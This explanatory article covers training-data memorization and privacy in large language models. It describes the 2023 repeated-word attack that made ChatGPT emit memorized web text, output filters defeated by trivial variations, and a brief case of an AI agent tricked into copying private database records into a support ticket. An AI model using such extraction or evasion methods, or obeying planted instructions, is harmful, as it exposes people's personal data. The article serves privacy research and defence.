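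Yona and colleagues tested this by switching off the neurons responsible, which sharply reduced the enlarged vectors. They also designed a small correction to LLaMA-2 that stopped the divergence in their examples. Similar corrections to three models changed their scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. The results are good evidence about the cause, at least in these models. The same cause would also explain why only single-token words worked on ChatGPT, since repeating a word made of several tokens never produces a run of identical tokens.

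Yona and colleagues also found that some inputs with no exact repetition set off the same mechanism, so a filter that looks only for repeated words would miss them. This supports the warning about blocking one prompt, though they did not measure how often such inputs lead to leaks.

The mechanism also doesn't explain why ChatGPT revealed so much training data. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the link between divergence and leaked training data is still unclear. Their main example, a passage about 3D printing, paraphrases a web page and would not have passed the 50-token test. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, all 12 open models diverged, but LLaMA 65B produced memorized text in less than 0.14% of cases. ChatGPT must have differed in some other way, perhaps by having memorized more.

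### Were Google researchers exposing a rival?

Seven of the 2023 paper's ten authors, including Ippolito, worked at least partly for Google DeepMind, and they called ChatGPT the least private model they had studied. Readers may reasonably ask whether they were simply trying to embarrass a competitor.

As well as ChatGPT, the researchers tested 17 models that anyone can download, from several organizations. They used the earlier kind of extraction attack on these, and every model produced memorized text. None came from Google, so these tests could not show whether Google's models were any better.

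The 2025 version partly fills that gap. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent responses were copied, from 23 documents. ChatGPT's copying rate under attack had been about 3%. The comparison favors Google, but Gemini came out after the attack was public, so its developers had a chance to prepare for it.

The team noticed the behaviour on 11 July 2023, sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing to give the company time to act. They thank OpenAI in the paper for working with them on a fix. The trick would not have stayed secret for long anyway, because other researchers had independently noticed it in early August, though they didn't realize that the output was training data.

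Rivalry may have affected which product the team attacked, but the result probably wasn't faked. 404 Media's reporter searched for passages from the published output and found them on the open web. The rates are harder for outsiders to confirm because ChatGPT was already refusing the request when the paper came out.

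## What memorization means for users' privacy

In her Schmidt Sciences profile, Ippolito lists "privacy and security issues in large language model systems" among her research interests. Without a press comment from her on users' privacy, this is the nearest thing to a personal statement.

Her co-authored papers go further. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues warned that a model could violate people's expectations of privacy by repeating their public details in a surprising context. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues agreed that even public data can raise privacy concerns. By that standard, the founder whose email signature ChatGPT reproduced in 2023 had a fair complaint, even though the signature was already on the web.

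### Three kinds of leak

People use the word "leak" for events with different causes. In the 2023 attack, ChatGPT repeated text from the web, and some of the people whose details it revealed may never have used a chatbot. A model can also repeat private chats that its developer used as training data. AVID, a project that catalogues AI failures, gives the example of Lee-Luda, a South Korean chatbot.

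Other leaks come from faults in the service around the model, not from memorization. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists several from 2025. A flaw in Meta's chatbot let users read other people's prompts. A breach at OmniGPT compromised more than 34 million messages. People who pressed a share button in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, unknowingly made more than 370,000 conversations searchable online. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* (Belanger, 2025) reported that ChatGPT conversations also turned up in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website managers which searches lead to their pages.

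Memorization and data leaks call for different remedies. A user who stops a company from training on a chat keeps it out of future models, but someone can still steal it from the company's servers. A company can secure an exposed database or withdraw a shared link, but it can't easily remove one chat from a model it has already trained.

Legal writers disagree about how closely a trained model resembles a database. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, argues that the comparison misleads regulators about how the models work and where the privacy risk comes from. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it for copyright purposes, even if no one extracts it. Both can be right about most of the training data, since a model memorizes only some of it. The difference from a database is less reassuring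 for people whose details are in the memorized part.

### What makes a model memorize a passage

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), Ippolito and her five co-authors measured three causes of memorization: model size, how often a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. They used four sizes of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and about 500,000 passages, deliberately including many that occur often in the data. They tested for discoverable memorization by giving each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage.

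Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages memorized. The relationship is logarithmic, so doubling the size adds nearly 6 points. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the team also tried the passages on GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

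Repetition also increased memorization. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, but the 2.7-billion-parameter version had memorized over half of those that appeared 100 times. Longer prompts also led the models to reproduce more. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

These percentages come from a sample full of repeated text, so they greatly overstate overall memorization. The team estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Size is also a poor guide to memorization when comparing models from different developers. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family had memorized less of the same collection than the smallest GPT-Neo. Meta had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different mix of text, and Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell which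 change explained the result.

More recent models can memorize far longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested downloadable models on 200 books. The amount memorized varied enormously by model and book, and in extreme cases was the entire book. Popular books probably appear in the training data many times, in copies and quotations, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would memorize something a user typed once.

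### Removing duplicates

If repetition causes memorization, developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates. Lee and colleagues found many, including a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web pages.

They tried two methods. One used a suffix array, the sorted index described earlier, to find passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once. The other, which Ippolito ran, looked for nearly identical documents, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. It splits each document into overlapping five-token sequences and estimates what share of the two documents' distinct sequences appears in both. If each document has 100 distinct sequences and they share 90, there are 110 distinct sequences between them, so the similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or 82%. A slower comparison then checks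 the likely matches.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4 and had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. They measured the share of tokens that belonged to a copied run of at least 50:

| Training text | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
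| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Both methods sharply reduced copying without making the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Carlini and colleagues later found that removing repeated passages did not reduce copying of the passages that had appeared most often, perhaps because the software had missed slightly different copies.

Deduplication therefore mainly helps people whose details appear on many pages, and does nothing about a number that appears only once. Lee and colleagues warned that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they thought developers should never use for training.

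### Blocking copied output

A developer can also block copied text as the model generates it, without changing the model itself. Ippolito proposed a way to do this, according to the contributions note in her 2022 paper on verbatim memorization. Before adding each token, the program checks whether the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the program picks a different one.

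Searching the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so the program uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. For a collection of about 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes because it listed only sequences that appeared repeatedly.

The filter worked as Ippolito had designed it to, but she and her colleagues then showed why that wasn't enough. When it ruled out a token, the next most likely one was often a trivial variation, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different space, and the model could then continue the memorized passage.

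GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had the same weakness. With its filter on, it did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when the researchers gave the variables French names, it produced the function with French names throughout.

Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorization in undefended models when they counted near copies as well as exact ones. They chose the threshold for a near copy by looking at examples, and warned that it could lead them to count too many or too few. In 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used a different method in *How much more extraction risk do we find* and also found significantly more risk when they included near copies.

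A phone number with one wrong digit is useless or belongs to somebody else, but the right number with different spacing is as harmful as an exact copy. A phone number can also be shorter than ten tokens, so a filter that checks only for ten-token matches could miss it. In the 2022 tests, the filter would not have listed a number that appeared only once, whatever its length.

### Copying in ordinary use

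None of this shows how often people receive copied text without trying to extract it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues, another team that included Ippolito, studied this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 harmless writing requests, then searched ten terabytes of web text for passages of at least 50 characters that matched the responses.

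Such matches made up 7% to 15% of the output on average, depending on the model. Real conversations from two public collections gave similar rates. People writing on similar subjects copied less. In all three categories the team compared, the typical human text contained no match, though some film reviewers had plagiarized older reviews.

Much of the overlap was harmless, since 50 characters is short enough to catch stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% had one of 1,000. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average, but they still occasionally copied 600 or 700 characters.

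The results show that copying can happen without an attack. They provide little information about personal data, because the team did not measure it separately and a phone number alone is too short to count as a match.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record in the training data can change the outcome. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's effect on the parameters and adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, the guarantee for any possible outcome is:

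P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record)

The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. Practical versions add a very small extra term, which the following example ignores.

Suppose a model that has never seen a particular ten-digit number would produce it by luck once in ten billion attempts. With ε = 2, adding one record that contains the number can multiply this chance by at most e², or about 7.4, so it remains negligible.

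If the number appears in five records, the limit becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the chance could rise to about one in 450,000. This is why Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* warned in 2020 that differential privacy won't prevent a model from memorizing content that appears often enough.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Katherine Lee, who has written several of these papers with Ippolito, gave an example in her talk *Memorization in Language Models* (Lee, 2022). Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob asks about custody of the children, and soon two other people are discussing it. If each message is a record, removing any one message leaves the secret in the others.

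Differential privacy also makes models worse, and in 2022 Ippolito and colleagues wrote that no leading large language model used it. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record. Google judged that it performed similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier, which is still a large loss of performance for a commercial chatbot.

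### A phone number typed once

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement for her sofa and includes her phone number, which she never types into a chatbot again. Five things have to happen for the number to reach a stranger through memorization.

**The company trains on the chat.** The evidence for this step is strong. All the developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) trained on users' chats by default, and most, but not all, let users opt out. Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only with their permission. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in September 2025 it began training on them unless the user opted out, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who didn't. Business customers kept their protections.

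OpenAI said it might train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, even if the user had opted out. These were the policies in September 2025, and they can change quickly, as Anthropic's reversal shows. The woman also can't tell from a default setting whether the company selected her chat for training.

**The number survives filtering.** Some companies, but not all, say they remove identifying information from chats before training, according to Stanford HAI. Software can fairly easily find a phone number in the usual format. Details in unusual forms are harder to catch, such as Lee's example of an email address written as "lastname AT website DOT com". There appear to be no public figures on how often companies' filters miss a phone number, so the evidence is mostly what the companies say.

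Carlini and colleagues concluded that models rarely memorize text that appears only once in the training data, which is reassuring for users' privacy. But their main experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they expected much larger models to memorize passages repeated only a few times.

Lee noted that models retain recent training examples better than older ones. Mireshghallah and Li point out that later training stages use smaller datasets, repeat them more and often include users' data. If the sofa chat is used in one of those stages, the model may be trained on the number several times even though the woman typed it once.

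The stranger would have to get the woman's number out of the model. Memorized text was easiest to recover when the prompt included a long stretch of the text before it, which the stranger can't supply without the chat. A short prompt with her name might work, but the model could refuse or invent a number. A repeated-word attack like the one in 2023 might produce her number by chance, but the attacker couldn't choose whose number came out. The available experiments mostly concern public web text, so they are a poor guide to how often this would work on chats.

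**The stranger recognizes the text as real.** Researchers confirmed the 2023 results by finding the same passages online, but a private chat has no public copy. Statistical tests can help assess whether a text was in a model's training data. Ivan Habernal, a researcher who discussed these tests in a 2026 talk, said they provide evidence but not definitive proof, according to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*. If the text includes a phone number, a stranger can check it more simply by calling.

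Multiplying the chances of each step, given that the previous ones had happened, would give an estimate of the overall risk. If every step had a one in ten chance, the result would be one in 100,000. That figure is only illustrative, since nobody has published good data for most of the steps. But a risk that small for one person can still matter to a company, which would expect about 1,000 such cases among 100 million users in the same position.

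### Is memorization the wrong worry?

Mireshghallah, also at Carnegie Mellon, and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorization. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 48% concerned the leakage of training data. Another 44% concerned the direct exposure of chats, mostly through technical work on training or running models without pooling everyone's data in one place. Less than 8% covered everything else.

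That remainder includes some serious risks, none of which requires the model to have memorized anything about the victim. In one case, an attacker tricked an AI agent with access to a company's database into copying private records into a support ticket. In another, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to account security questions. A model can also work out a person's location from an apparently anonymous photo.

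The incidents known so far favor Mireshghallah and Li's argument. Breaches and sharing faults have exposed tens of millions of private messages, while the best-documented extractions from models recovered text that was already on the web. But their count of papers measures researchers' attention, not harm, so it can't show how much attention each risk deserves. Leaks through memorization may also be harder to notice, because someone extracting a phone number can look like any other user.

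They also accept that memorization is a real danger when developers use users' data in the later stages of training. That danger is more relevant when companies train on chats by default, and the same stored chats are what a thief would steal. Lee suggested training shared models only on text that people meant to be public, and doing any further training on a user's own data locally. Mireshghallah and Li likewise recommend limiting the data that leaves a user's device, which would reduce the risk from both breaches and memorization.
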